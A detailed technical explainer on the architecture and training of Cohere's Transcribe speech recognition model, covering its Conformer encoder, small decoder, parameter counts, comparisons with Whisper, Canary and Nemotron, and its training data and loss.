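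Fast Conformer also has an optional form for long recordings, in which each position attends only to the 128 positions on either side, about 10 seconds each way, and to one extra position that attends to the whole recording. This raises the longest recording that fits on one A100 from 25 minutes to 675. On Earnings-21, a set of company earnings calls, WER also fell, from 17.65 percent when the ordinary model transcribed 20-second pieces to 11.85 percent when the modified one processed each call in a single pass. Some of the improvement may come from the modified model's additional training, but the gap is large enough to suggest that cutting recordings into pieces makes transcripts less accurate. vLLM's code for Transcribe doesn't support this form of attention.

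### How it differs from Whisper's encoder

OpenAI's Whisper has a plain Transformer encoder. In its large version 3, the encoder has 32 layers and the same width as Transcribe's, 1,280. The only convolutions are two at the start, which halve the length of the sequence. Each layer consists of attention and one feed-forward module. Before the first layer, the model adds a different fixed pattern of numbers to the vector at each position in the sequence, so it represents absolute positions rather than the distances between them.

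Whisper also always processes 30 seconds of audio, padding shorter clips with silence, so the four-second sentence about the meeting with Dana takes up 1,500 vectors in Whisper's encoder and 50 in Transcribe's. A full 30 seconds takes up 375 vectors in Transcribe, so its attention compares a sixteenth as many pairs of vectors as Whisper's.

Transcribe has a lower WER than Whisper on the English leaderboard, but this is weak evidence that its encoder is better, because the models also differ in size and training data. Gulati and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized models is better evidence for the Conformer. However, those models were small and trained on less than a thousand hours of audiobooks. A plain Transformer might close some of the gap if it could learn local patterns from several hundred times as much speech.

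### How large the encoder is

The encoder file in OpenVoiceOS's full-precision conversion is 7.59 gigabytes, or about 1.9 billion parameters at four bytes each. The file includes a final matrix that shortens each vector from 1,280 numbers to the 1,024 that the decoder takes.

Neither Cohere's announcement nor the model's documentation page gives the number of layers. KevinLi11, in *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026 (LLM-ASR)*, a version of the model adapted to Huawei's AI processors, puts it at 48. The file size offers a way to check this, because the width determines nearly all of a layer's parameters:

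- The two feed-forward modules have two matrices each, of 1,280 × 5,120 numbers, or 26.2 million in total.
- Attention has five matrices of 1,280 × 1,280, for queries, keys, values, distances and output, or 8.2 million.
- The matrices in the convolution module have 3 × 1,280 × 1,280 numbers, or 4.9 million.

This adds up to 39.3 million parameters per layer and 1.89 billion for 48 layers. With the shortening step, the final matrix and some small terms, the total comes to almost exactly 7.59 gigabytes. Another conversion, *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026 (ONNX)*, lists only 33 layers in files of about 5.2 gigabytes. An encoder of that size would have 1.3 billion parameters, too few for a model with two billion in total, so 48 layers is almost certainly right.

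A Conformer layer has about twice as many parameters as a plain Transformer layer of the same width, mostly because of its second feed-forward module. *Automatic Speech Recognition*, which documents a converted copy of the speech model OmniASR, describes a model with only one billion parameters, whose plain Transformer encoder also has 48 layers and a width of 1,280. If Gulati and colleagues had not held the number of parameters constant, the Conformer's advantage could have come simply from its size.

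Transcribe's encoder is also larger than any that Rekesh and colleagues tested. Their largest model had 42 layers, a width of 1,024 and 1.1 billion parameters. Its WER on LibriSpeech's harder test set was 2.52 percent, compared with 2.88 percent for a 24-layer, 600-million-parameter version trained on the same data, so accuracy was still improving with size. They did not have to change the layers, although first training the largest model on audio without transcripts helped keep it stable.

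Cohere seems to have changed little about the encoder's design except its size. OpenVoiceOS points out that Hugging Face's software uses the same configuration class for Transcribe's encoder as for the encoder of Parakeet, a family of speech recognizers from NVIDIA.

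## The Transformer decoder and why it is small

The decoder turns the encoder's vectors into text. It is an ordinary Transformer with eight layers and no convolutions, and its roughly 169 million parameters make up about 8 percent of the model. Speech models that join an encoder and a decoder through cross-attention are called attention encoder-decoder (AED) models. Whisper and NVIDIA's Canary are two examples. Transcribe's decoder closely resembles that of Canary, which Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues introduced in *Less is More* (2024).

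### One step of generation

The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities that the decoder gives to its tokens, one step at a time:

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | H) = P(y₁ | H) · P(y₂ | y₁, H) · … · P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, H)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens and H stands for the encoder's vectors. Every factor after the first depends on earlier tokens, so the decoder can't predict the tenth token until it has produced the ninth.

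Suppose the transcript so far reads "The meeting with" and "Dana" is a single token. The next step goes as follows:

1. The software looks up the newest token, "with", in a table that holds a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 16,384 tokens. It adds a second vector that represents the token's place in the sequence.
2. Self-attention adds information from the tokens so far.
3. Cross-attention adds information from the encoder's vectors.
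4. A feed-forward module processes the result.
5. The vector passes through operations 2 to 4 seven more times, with different trained weights in each layer.
6. A last matrix turns the vector into 16,384 scores, one per token, and the formula that attention uses for its weights turns the scores into probabilities. If "Dana" scores 1.4 higher than "Donna", it is about four times as probable, because e to the power of 1.4 is about 4.1.

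The decoder numbers its tokens from the start of the sequence, while the encoder tracks order by the distances between positions. Hugging Face's documentation gives the decoder's limit as 1,024 tokens, far more than 35 seconds of speech would need.

The self-attention has eight heads, each with queries, keys and values of 128 numbers. It is "masked", which means that a token can't draw on later ones. The score that position i gives to position j is

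s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √128 if j ≤ i, and −∞ if j > i

A score of −∞ becomes a weight of exactly zero. The mask matters in training, when the software feeds in the whole correct transcript at once and the model has to predict each token from those before it. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token. During generation there are no later tokens to hide, but the mask still keeps each new token from changing the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software can store them and do new calculations only for the newest token.

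In cross-attention, the encoder's vectors don't change as the decoder generates the transcript, so the software can compute their keys and values once per clip. Cross-attention needs no causal mask because the whole recording is available from the start. The attention weights also aren't required to move forward through the recording as the text grows, so the decoder has to learn to track its position. AED models sometimes fail to do this and repeat or skip a phrase.

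The feed-forward module uses one matrix to widen the vector to 4,096 numbers and a second to bring it back to 1,024. Between the two, it sets every negative number to zero, which is a simpler function than the encoder's swish.

The software can use beam search instead of always taking the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial transcripts and drops the least probable ones as it goes, so a word that ranks second at first can still end up in the final transcript if later words fit it better. Puvvada and colleagues kept five partial transcripts for Canary's main results. Each additional one adds computation to every step.

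### The tokens that set the language and punctuation

The settings tokens that come before the first word are called the prompt. Whisper used such a prompt to let one model handle several tasks, and Canary, which transcribes and translates English, German, Spanish and French, extended it. Puvvada and colleagues describe this order, here for turning English speech into German text:

| Position | What the token specifies | Value |
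|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of the transcript | – |
| 2 | Language of the audio | English |
| 3 | Task | Translate |
| 4 | Language of the text | German |
| 5 | Punctuation and capital letters | On |

Canary needs a separate text language because it translates both to and from English, whereas Whisper translates only into English. The punctuation token was also new.

Transcribe's prompt is "token-for-token" the same as Canary's, according to OpenVoiceOS, whose conversion of Transcribe runs in unmodified software written for Canary. The prompt probably comes from a later version of Canary, because it begins with a start-of-context marker that is missing from the 2024 description of Canary. OpenVoiceOS built its files to match those of Canary-1B-v2, a newer model in the series.

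Users of Transcribe control only two of the settings, a single language code and a switch for punctuation. Hugging Face's software builds the prompt from them. With punctuation switched off, the sentence comes out as "the meeting with dana starts at nine on monday morning".

The settings affect the decoder's output in the same way as any other preceding text. Each special token has its own vector in the table, which later tokens use through self-attention. In training, the "off" token always came before transcripts without capitals or commas, so after it the decoder gives "monday" a high probability and "Monday" a low one. The language token shifts probabilities in a similar way but doesn't block words from other languages.

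Cohere adopted the punctuation switch mainly because of its training data. Some public collections, such as Multilingual LibriSpeech, have transcripts without punctuation or capitals. If Cohere had mixed these with ordinary transcripts without labelling them, the model would have had no indication of which style to produce, and its punctuation might have been inconsistent. Leaving them out would have wasted good recordings. Canary's developers had the same problem, since only about 48,000 of their 81,500 hours of audio had punctuated transcripts.

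### Where the 169 million parameters are

The dimensions in Hugging Face's documentation are enough to work out the size of the decoder:

| Part | Dimensions | Millions of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention in one layer | 4 × 1,024 × 1,024 | 4.2 |
| Cross-attention in one layer | 4 × 1,024 × 1,024 | 4.2 |
| Feed-forward module in one layer | 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 | 8.4 |
| **All eight layers** | 8 × 16.8 million | 134.2 |
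| Table of token vectors | 16,384 × 1,024 | 16.8 |
| Output matrix | 1,024 × 16,384 | 16.8 |
| Table of positions | 1,024 × 1,024 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | 168.8 |

The four matrices in each attention module produce the queries, keys, values and output. Small terms, such as the constants added after each matrix, bring the total to 169.0 million. At four bytes each, that is 676 megabytes, exactly the size of OpenVoiceOS's full-precision decoder file. (The position table may hold a fixed pattern, as in Canary, in which case those numbers are not trained.)

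Transcribe uses separate matrices for looking up tokens and for scoring them, and together they make up a fifth of its decoder. Some models save space by using the same matrix for both.

The decoder has 8.2 percent of the model's parameters, while the encoder has about 1.9 billion parameters. Other AED models divide their parameters much more evenly. Canary's decoder layers have the same dimensions as Transcribe's, but there are 24 of them, and they account for about 40 percent of a one-billion-parameter model. Whisper large-v2's decoder has more than half of the model's parameters.

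### Why decoder parameters cost more time

A parameter in the decoder slows transcription far more than one in the encoder. The transcript of a 35-second clip of someone speaking at 150 words per minute has about 88 words, or perhaps 120 tokens.

The encoder processes all 438 positions together, so the processor fetches each of the encoder's 1.9 billion weights from memory once and uses it for every position. This takes about 830 billion multiplications.

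The decoder runs 120 times. Each step uses only about 134 million of its weights, because the decoder looks up a single row of the token table and computes the keys and values for cross-attention only in the first step. That comes to 16 billion multiplications for the whole transcript, or 2 percent of the encoder's arithmetic. However, each step processes a single token, and the processor has to fetch the weights again for the next one. Over 120 steps it fetches 16 billion weights, more than eight times as many as for the encoder.

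An NVIDIA A100 GPU can do roughly 150 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one weight from memory. The encoder does more than enough arithmetic to fill that time, but the decoder does so little that the GPU mostly waits for data.

Instead of a small decoder, a speech recognition model can use a language model to write the transcript. The table compares Transcribe with a 1.7-billion-parameter text model, the size given in the name of a competing speech model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The assumptions are two bytes per weight and a processor that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second from memory, about the rate of an A100.

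| | Transcribe's decoder | 1.7-billion-parameter text model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights per token | 134 million | 1.7 billion |
| Data per token | 0.27 GB | 3.4 GB |
| Data for 120 tokens | 32 GB | 408 GB |
| Shortest possible time | 16 ms | 204 ms |

Real steps take longer than this minimum, and measurements of other models also show that decoding takes most of the time. *Aligner-Encoders* (2025) gives timings for a small AED model with a 100-million-parameter encoder, processing eight 11.5-second clips at once. The encoder took 32 milliseconds, and each decoder step took 8.5 milliseconds, including 3.5 for reshuffling stored data for a beam search with six candidates. A transcript of 100 tokens therefore needed 850 milliseconds of decoding, 96 percent of the total.

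*X-AuT* (2026) reports similar figures for a speech model built on a language model. On an NVIDIA H800, the encoder took 88 of the total 1,672 milliseconds. Removing four of the encoder's 18 layers reduced the total time by only 2.6 percent.

The advantage of a small decoder shrinks when a server transcribes many recordings together. With 64 recordings, the processor can fetch a weight once and use it for 64 tokens, so the amount of arithmetic matters more, and the two designs differ much less in arithmetic. If the audio also took up 438 positions in the text model, that model would need about 950 billion multiplications for the clip, not counting its encoder, while Transcribe needs about 850 billion in total. This may partly explain why Cohere reports three times the throughput of similarly sized competitors rather than closer to thirteen times.

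The saving also depends on the software storing keys and values for reuse. OpenVoiceOS's converted decoder takes in the encoder's vectors at every step and has no place to store their keys and values, so it recomputes them for each token. For the 35-second clip, this adds about 7 billion multiplications per token, over 50 times as many as the rest of the step requires. Over the whole transcript, the added computation roughly equals the encoder's.

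### How much accuracy a smaller decoder costs

Cohere cites three earlier projects as precedents for its small decoder. The first is Hugging Face's *Distil-Whisper*. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) started from Whisper large-v2, which has 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers. They kept the encoder unchanged and removed all but the first and last decoder layers. They then trained the two remaining layers on about 21,000 hours of English speech, with Whisper's own transcripts as the target. They also trained the small decoder to match the probabilities Whisper gave to every possible token, which provide more information than the correct token alone.

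The resulting model has 756 million parameters instead of 1.55 billion and is 5.8 times as fast on single clips. On short clips from four collections that Gandhi and colleagues kept out of training, average WER rose from 9.1 to 10.1 percent. The change varied widely between collections. The small model was slightly better than the original on SPGISpeech, which consists of financial calls, but its WER was about 50 percent higher on FLEURS, where people read out sentences from Wikipedia.

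Gandhi and colleagues also tried other numbers of layers in shorter training runs. The WER here is an average over three datasets that were not in the training data.

| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Millions of parameters | Relative speed | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 1,543 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| 32 | 16 | 1,124 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| 32 | 8 | 914 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 32 | 4 | 809 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 32 | 2 | 756 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
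| 16 | 2 | 441 | 8.6 | 10.5 |

Removing half of the decoder's layers barely raised WER. Removing more raised it further, and with eight layers, the number in Transcribe, WER was 0.7 points higher than in the original model. Halving the encoder did much more harm. It removed 315 million parameters and added 3.1 points, whereas going from 16 decoder layers to two removed 368 million and added 2.0. This comparison probably slightly overstates the harm from halving the encoder, because an encoder that has lost half its layers may need more than a short training run to recover.

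The kinds of errors also changed. On long recordings, the two-layer model added fewer words that nobody had said and repeated itself less often, but it substituted one word for another more often, in 5.3 percent of cases instead of 3.9. These changes nearly cancelled out, and the small model's WER was 11.6 percent, compared with 11.7 for the original. A plausible explanation for the changes is that a small decoder follows the sound more closely and has less knowledge of language to correct it with.

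OpenAI made a similar change in 2024 with Whisper large-v3-turbo, which has four decoder layers instead of 32. *Training and Inference Efficiency of Encoder-Decoder Speech Models* (Żelasko, Dhawan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained the model further on speech recognition only and said it didn't expect the model to translate well.

Żelasko, Dhawan and colleagues at NVIDIA then ran the experiment most relevant to Transcribe. They reduced Canary's decoder from 24 layers to four, and then increased its encoder from 24 layers to 32. The smaller decoder started from random values, as Transcribe's presumably did, whereas Whisper's small decoders were cut-down versions of large ones. The team measured speed on one RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation graphics card. The translation score is an average of COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, where higher is better.

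| Model | Millions of parameters | RTFx | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary-1B | 1,018 | 345 | 82.7 |
| Decoder with 4 layers | 680 | 1,097 | 82.1 |
| And encoder with 32 layers | 882 | 992 | 83.5 |

The larger encoder more than made up for the loss in translation quality. On the English leaderboard, the final model had a WER of 6.50 percent, compared with 6.51 percent for the original design after about the same amount of training. Żelasko and colleagues found that accuracy fell with the small decoder alone, although they don't give its WER. The experiment therefore supports moving parameters from the decoder to the encoder, but not simply deleting them.

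Removing 20 decoder layers cut processing time by about 2 seconds per 1,000 seconds of audio, or 0.1 seconds per layer. Adding eight encoder layers increased it by about 0.1 seconds in total. An encoder layer therefore takes about an eighth as much time as a decoder layer, although it has about 50% more parameters.

The model with the small decoder became unstable during training when some of the translations in its data were far too long for the audio. The original Canary had remained stable despite the same flaw. Żelasko and colleagues suspect that small decoders are less robust to wrong labels. If so, Cohere's choice of a small decoder makes it more important to clean the training data.

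These results suggest that Transcribe's design is sensible, but Cohere has not published a comparison of different decoder sizes in Transcribe itself, or said why it chose eight layers instead of four. The earlier tests also covered only English and three other European languages. A decoder might have more to do in Japanese, where the words for "meeting" (会議) and "doubt" (懐疑) are both pronounced *kaigi* and only the context shows which characters to write. However, Transcribe's encoder has 48 layers and draws on the whole clip, so it may already have identified the right word before the decoder starts.

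### Speech models built on language models

Several of Transcribe's competitors, including Qwen3-ASR, IBM's Granite Speech and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, instead use a large language model to write the transcript. In this design, an encoder usually turns the audio into vectors of the same length as the language model's token vectors. The language model receives these vectors alongside a written instruction and continues with the transcript. It needs no cross-attention because its self-attention covers both the audio and the text.

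Cohere concedes that a model with this design is cheaper to train, but argues that it is slower and more expensive to run. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model on every recording, so running costs matter more for a company that transcribes calls all day.

Starting from a pretrained text model reduces the training needed, because the model has already learned spelling, grammar and many names, and mainly has to learn how sounds correspond to them. Transcribe was trained on half a million hours of speech, or about 4.5 billion words at 150 words per minute, whereas language models are usually trained on trillions.

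Gandhi and colleagues describe speculative decoding, which can recover some of the lost speed. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The software keeps the proposals up to the first one that the large model would not have chosen. The transcript is exactly what the large model would have produced alone, but the processor fetches the large model's weights less often. With Distil-Whisper making the proposals, Whisper large-v2 ran twice as fast, compared with 5.8 times as fast for Distil-Whisper by itself.

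The language model doesn't seem to add much accuracy on standard English tests. In Cohere's launch leaderboard figures, Transcribe had an average WER of 5.42 percent, Granite 4.0 1B Speech 5.52 and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B 5.76. Both competitors did better than Transcribe on Earnings-22, a set of company calls, where knowledge of business terms and names might help. But on SPGISpeech, which also consists of financial calls, Qwen3-ASR did better and Granite did worse, so differences in training data may explain the results just as well. AED models have remained competitive since then. Cohere reports that Transcribe 2, which apparently has the same kind of encoder and decoder, has the lowest English WER of any open-weight model.

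The stronger argument for a language model is that it can do a wider range of tasks. The most ambitious example so far is Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which NVIDIA (2026) announced on 28 October. Żelasko and Dhawan, who had shown how well a small decoder can work, co-wrote the announcement. According to TrustList's *Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe 30B-A4B* (2026), an entry in a software directory, the user selects the task with a written instruction. The user can ask for a word-for-word or tidied transcript, speaker labels, or an answer to a question about the recording. The prompt for Cohere's Transcribe can express only the settings the model was trained on.

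Users can also give Nemotron context, such as a list of names. If they say that Dana will be at the meeting, the model is more likely to write "Dana" than "Donna" even when the sound is unclear. Transcribe has no comparable feature, and it can get the same name wrong throughout a long recording. Nemotron also accepts recordings of up to an hour and up to 65,536 input tokens. At Transcribe's rate of 12.5 vectors per second, an hour of audio would take up 45,000 of those tokens, so Nemotron may be able to use what someone said in the first minute to interpret a word in the fiftieth.

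Translation is a weaker argument for this design, since Canary does it with an ordinary decoder. It is still harder for the decoder than transcription, because the words change and often come in a different order. A language model already trained on both languages therefore has an advantage. According to PyTorchKR's *NVIDIA, 40개 언어 받아쓰기와 화자 구분, 번역을 한 모델로 처리하는 Nemotron 3.5* (2026), Nemotron transcribes 40 languages and translates between English and 31 others.

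These abilities require a much larger model. Nemotron's language model has about 30 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, which divides parts of each layer into many alternatives and uses only a few of them for each token. It uses about 4.3 billion parameters per token, 32 times as many as Transcribe's decoder. All 30 billion still have to be in memory, since the next token may need different ones. At two bytes each, they take up 60 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's example uses an H100, a data-center processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. PyTorchKR notes that only a version with four-bit weights is supported on consumer graphics cards such as the RTX 5090.

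A speech model built on a language model, such as Nemotron, can still be fast enough for large archives on suitable hardware. TrustList repeats NVIDIA's figure for Nemotron of up to 2,238 seconds of audio per second on one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell card, and about half that with the open-source software available on release day. The leaderboard's figure of 525 for Transcribe comes from an older processor and different software, so the two figures can't be used to compare the models' efficiency.

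## How the model was trained

Training sets the roughly two billion numbers that Transcribe uses in its calculations. Cohere started with random values and adjusted them on half a million hours of speech so that the model would give high probabilities to the correct transcripts.

### The goal and the loss

Cohere Labs writes in its documentation that it "deliberately focused on minimizing word error rate" (WER) and trained the model with "standard supervised cross-entropy". WER was the goal, and cross-entropy was the loss, the number that the training procedure reduced. Cao told BetaKit that the focus on WER influenced the choice of architecture, data mix and evaluations, so WER probably guided the team's decisions between training runs. For example, they could have trained two versions and kept the one with the lower error rate.

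For one recording, the cross-entropy is

L = −(1/n) · [ln P(y₁ | H) + ln P(y₂ | y₁, H) + … + ln P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, H)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the correct transcript and H stands for the encoder's vectors. Each logarithm gives the penalty for one token. A correct token with a probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61.

Gradient descent reduces the loss. For every parameter, the software computes how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly, and then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it. This only works if the loss responds to small changes, and WER usually doesn't. Suppose the model gets every word of the sentence about the meeting right except possibly the name:

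| Probability of "Dana" | Probability of "Donna" | Output | Penalty for this token | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.45 | Donna | 0.92 | 10% |
| 0.41 | 0.44 | Donna | 0.89 | 10% |
| 0.42 | 0.43 | Donna | 0.87 | 10% |
| 0.43 | 0.42 | Dana | 0.84 | 0% |

The cross-entropy penalty falls in every row, but WER stays at 10 percent until "Dana" becomes more probable than "Donna", then drops to zero. The slope of WER is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to determine which way to move the parameters.

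A lower cross-entropy usually means a lower WER, but not always. For example, raising the probability of a correct word from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the cross-entropy without changing the transcript. Cross-entropy also measures how well the model predicts commas and capital letters. The leaderboard removes these before it counts errors, so training only to lower its WER would not teach the model to punctuate.

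Another difference is that the decoder always receives the correct preceding tokens in training, but has to continue from its own output in use. After writing a wrong word, it has to continue from a kind of text it never received in training, and the cross-entropy doesn't measure how well it recovers.

### Training on expected word errors

Minimum word error rate training gets around the zero slope by averaging the number of errors over several candidate transcripts. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) gives the loss as

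L = P̂(h₁) · R(h₁) + P̂(h₂) · R(h₂) + … + P̂(hₖ) · R(hₖ)

The candidates h₁ to hₖ usually come from a beam search. R is the number of word errors in a candidate, and P̂ is its probability, rescaled so that the candidates' probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the correct transcript has a probability of 0.30, a second candidate with "Donna" has 0.40, and a third with "Donna" that also lacks "at" has 0.10. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125, so the expected number of errors is 0.375 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 + 0.125 · 2 = 0.75. If 0.05 of the original probability moves from the second candidate to the first, the expected number falls to 0.69. The error counts are whole numbers, but the expected number changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradient descent can reduce it.

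*Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Prabhavalkar, 2017) compared two ways of choosing candidate transcripts when training models with the same general design as Transcribe. Searching for the most probable transcripts worked better than drawing them at random from the model's probabilities. The training method reduced WER by up to 8.2 percent relative to the baseline, which would lower a WER of 10 percent to about 9.2 percent.

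The method has some practical drawbacks. *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) adds ordinary cross-entropy to the loss because training is otherwise unstable. According to *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), developers typically use the method for a last round of fine-tuning after the main training. This makes sense because an untrained model would produce only nonsense candidates. Generating candidates is also slow because the decoder produces each one token by token, whereas cross-entropy training processes all the tokens of the correct transcript at once.

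The gains also seem to be smaller for models like Transcribe than for older "hybrid" recognizers, which combined a neural network with separate components for pronunciation and word order. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* suggests this may be because cross-entropy training of a hybrid system scores each short frame of sound separately, while newer models already learn from whole transcripts.

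Cohere doesn't report a training stage of this kind, and its use of the word "standard" suggests there was none. The method looks worth trying, because Transcribe's small decoder could generate candidates with fairly little compute, but it's hard to guess from results on 2017 models how much it would help.

### What "from scratch" means

Cohere Labs states that it trained Transcribe from scratch, so no part of the model came from an existing text or audio model. Many other developers start with pretrained components. Puvvada and colleagues took Canary's encoder from an earlier NVIDIA recognizer and randomly initialized only the decoder. They found that this made training faster and the model better. They also describe Meta's translation model Seamless, whose developers pretrained several components on over 4 million hours of speech without transcripts and then trained them together on 125,000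 hours of labelled data. Cohere started Transcribe Arabic from the March model instead of training it from scratch.

The main drawback of starting from scratch is that Transcribe had to learn everything from recordings with transcripts, which are much scarcer than text or audio alone. Starting from scratch also takes more computing. Cohere hasn't published how much it used, but Canary's training offers a basis for a rough estimate. Puvvada and colleagues trained Canary in under 48 hours on 128 A100 processors. In each of 225,000 updates, every processor handled up to 360 seconds of audio, for a total of at most 2.9 million hours, or 33 times Canary's dataset. Transcribe needs about two and a half times as much arithmetic per second of audio. At the same efficiency, a single pass through its 500,000 hours would take the same 128 processors about a day. Full training on those processors could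 take anywhere from a few days to a month, depending on the number of passes.

Training without pretrained weights let Cohere choose every dimension of the model. A pretrained text model comes with a fixed width, number of layers and token list, and few are as small as Transcribe's decoder. Cohere could also release its weights under Apache 2.0 without having to consider the licence on someone else's.

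"From scratch" refers only to the weights, so other models may still have influenced Transcribe through its training data. For example, a later version of Whisper was trained on 5 million hours of speech, 4 million of which an earlier version had transcribed. Cohere also used synthetic data, which presumably came from an existing model.

### Half a million hours of speech

Cohere trained Transcribe on 500,000 hours of what it calls curated pairs of audio and transcript. The table compares this with other collections, including Granary and Granary v2, which NVIDIA has published for anyone to train on.

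| Model or dataset | Date | Hours of speech | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 2022 | 680,000, later 5 million | 96 |
| Canary | June 2024 | 86,000 | 4 |
| Granary | 2025 | nearly 650,000 for speech recognition | 25 |
| Transcribe | March 2026 | 500,000, plus synthetic data | 14 |
| Granary v2 | October 2026 | 463,000 | 48 |

The figure for the first Granary comes from NVIDIA's *Now We're Talking*, which also reports more than 350,000 hours for speech translation. PyTorchKR describes Granary v2 as a set of label manifests, files that list recordings with their labels. Granary v2 is close to Transcribe's training set in size but very different in content. It has only about 8.9 hours of Korean, from two sources, so a developer who used it to imitate Transcribe would have almost no Korean training data.

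The number of hours of training audio is a poor guide to accuracy. Puvvada and colleagues report an average word error rate of 6.50 percent for Canary on seven English test sets, compared with 7.16 percent for Whisper large-v3, which had nearly sixty times as much training data. Most of Whisper's extra hours had machine-generated transcripts, which can contain the errors of the model that produced them.

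After studying the model's errors, Cohere added synthetic data, but it doesn't say what kind or how much. It may have used a speech synthesizer to read out text full of difficult material, such as unusual names. The transcripts would then be exact, but the voices might be unrealistically clear. Cohere may instead have used a recognizer to transcribe real recordings, which would provide natural speech but less reliable text.

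*ufakzeka-kulak* (2026), which describes a small Turkish recognizer, shows a way to make such transcripts safer by having one model write the text and a second, independent model check it. The project chose both models and the required level of agreement using human-transcribed speech that it kept out of training. The check can still miss an error that both models make.

**Filtering.** Cohere cleaned parts of the data with an internal pipeline. Cleaning matters a great deal with cross-entropy because wrong transcripts produce the largest penalties, so a few of them can move the parameters far in the wrong direction. If a transcript contains a word that nobody spoke and the model rightly gives it a probability of 0.001, the penalty is 6.9, more than sixty times the penalty for a correct word at 0.9.

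Cohere has not published its data-cleaning rules, but simple rules can remove obvious mismatches between audio and transcript. *NLE* (2026), which presents a recognizer that edits a draft transcript, excludes clips longer than 80 seconds and clips that have too much text for their audio, meaning more than 0.66 characters per frame.

**Balancing.** A training set usually has far more speech in some languages than in others. If the software simply picked recordings at random, the model would hear little of the smaller languages. Cohere uses a proprietary method to balance the mix. Canary's method is public. Its software picks data from a language s with a probability proportional to

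(nₛ / N)^α

where nₛ is the number of hours in that language and N is the total. An α of 1 leaves the proportions as they are, and an α of 0 makes all languages equally likely. Puvvada and colleagues used 0.5, the square root. They also treated recordings of noise without speech as a language of their own. For Canary's transcription data, the formula gives these shares:

| Data | Thousands of hours | Share of hours (%) | Share in training (%) |
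|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.4 | 77.8 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 8.1 | 16.3 |
| German | 6.1 | 7.5 | 15.6 |
| French | 5.1 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| No speech | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

The software samples an hour of German speech about three times as often as an hour of English. It then applies the same formula to the datasets within each language. This repeats small datasets many times, so the model may start to memorize them.

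If Transcribe's data had the same share of English as Canary's, the other thirteen languages would average about 8,500 hours each. The real figure could be quite different.

Cohere checked whether its training data included recordings from public test sets. If it did, a low WER could partly reflect memorization. Overlap is a risk even for a careful developer because collections can share sources. For example, Multilingual LibriSpeech, which Cohere trained on, and LibriSpeech, which the leaderboard uses as a test, both come from the LibriVox audiobook project. Cohere says it compared the audio, but doesn't say how it did so or how much overlap it found and removed.

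Such a check can't remove the advantage a model gets from training on one part of a public collection and being tested on another. In many collections, the two parts have similar speakers, microphones and transcription habits, so the model will tend to do better on the test part even if it wasn't trained on any of those recordings. *NLE* names its training collections and marks three of its test sets as ones its model wasn't trained on, which makes this advantage easier to judge. Cohere has named only Multilingual LibriSpeech as a training collection, so readers can't separate its test results in the same way.

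### The tokenizer

The tokenizer is the program that divides text into tokens. Cohere built its list of 16,384 tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters. The program counts which two neighbouring units occur together most often in a large sample of text, adds that pair to the list as a new unit, and repeats this until the list is full. It then divides any new word by applying the same merges in the same order. If it has learned the right merges, "morning" goes through these stages:

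m o r n i n g → m o r n in g → m o r n ing → m or n ing → mor n ing → mor ning → morning

The word ends up as one token because it is common. A rarer word runs out of merges sooner and stays in several pieces.

Some characters are too rare to be on the token list. The "ř" in "Dvořák" might be one, since Czech isn't among the fourteen languages. Byte fallback lets the decoder write these characters as bytes. Computers store every character as one to four bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, so 256 extra tokens are enough to write anything. The decoder can produce "ř" as the bytes 197 and 153. Without the fallback, an "unknown" marker would replace the letter in the transcript. The model still has to get both bytes right, and its training included few examples of characters that rare.

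Canary has a separate list of 1,024 tokens for each language. Transcribe's fourteen languages share one list, which averages about 1,170 tokens per language but doesn't have to be divided evenly. Chinese needs thousands of characters, while Spanish and Portuguese can share many word pieces.

Cohere trained the tokenizer on text sampled from the same distribution as the training data, so languages with more data probably got more of the merges. The public tokenizer therefore gives outsiders a small clue to the language mix. If it splits Greek words into many more pieces than German ones, for instance, the sample probably contained less Greek than German, though differences in grammar and spelling also affect the number of pieces.

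### Added noise

Much of the speech in public collections is fairly clean, but Cohere wanted Transcribe to work in noisy places. Co-founder Nick Frosst gave the example of someone talking over a blender, according to BetaKit. During training, Cohere therefore mixed background noise into the recordings and left the transcripts unchanged, which trains the model to ignore the noise.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how loud the speech is compared with the noise. If S and N are the average power of the two, meaning the average of the squared measurements,

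SNR = 10 · log₁₀(S / N) decibels

Cohere used ratios from 0 to 30 decibels. At 0, speech and noise are equally strong. At 10, the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 30 a thousand times, so the noise is barely noticeable. To reach a chosen ratio, the software multiplies the noise by

g = √(S / (N · 10^(SNR/10)))

and adds it to the speech. If the speech has a power of 0.01, the noise has 0.04 and the target is 10 decibels, g is √0.025, or about 0.16.

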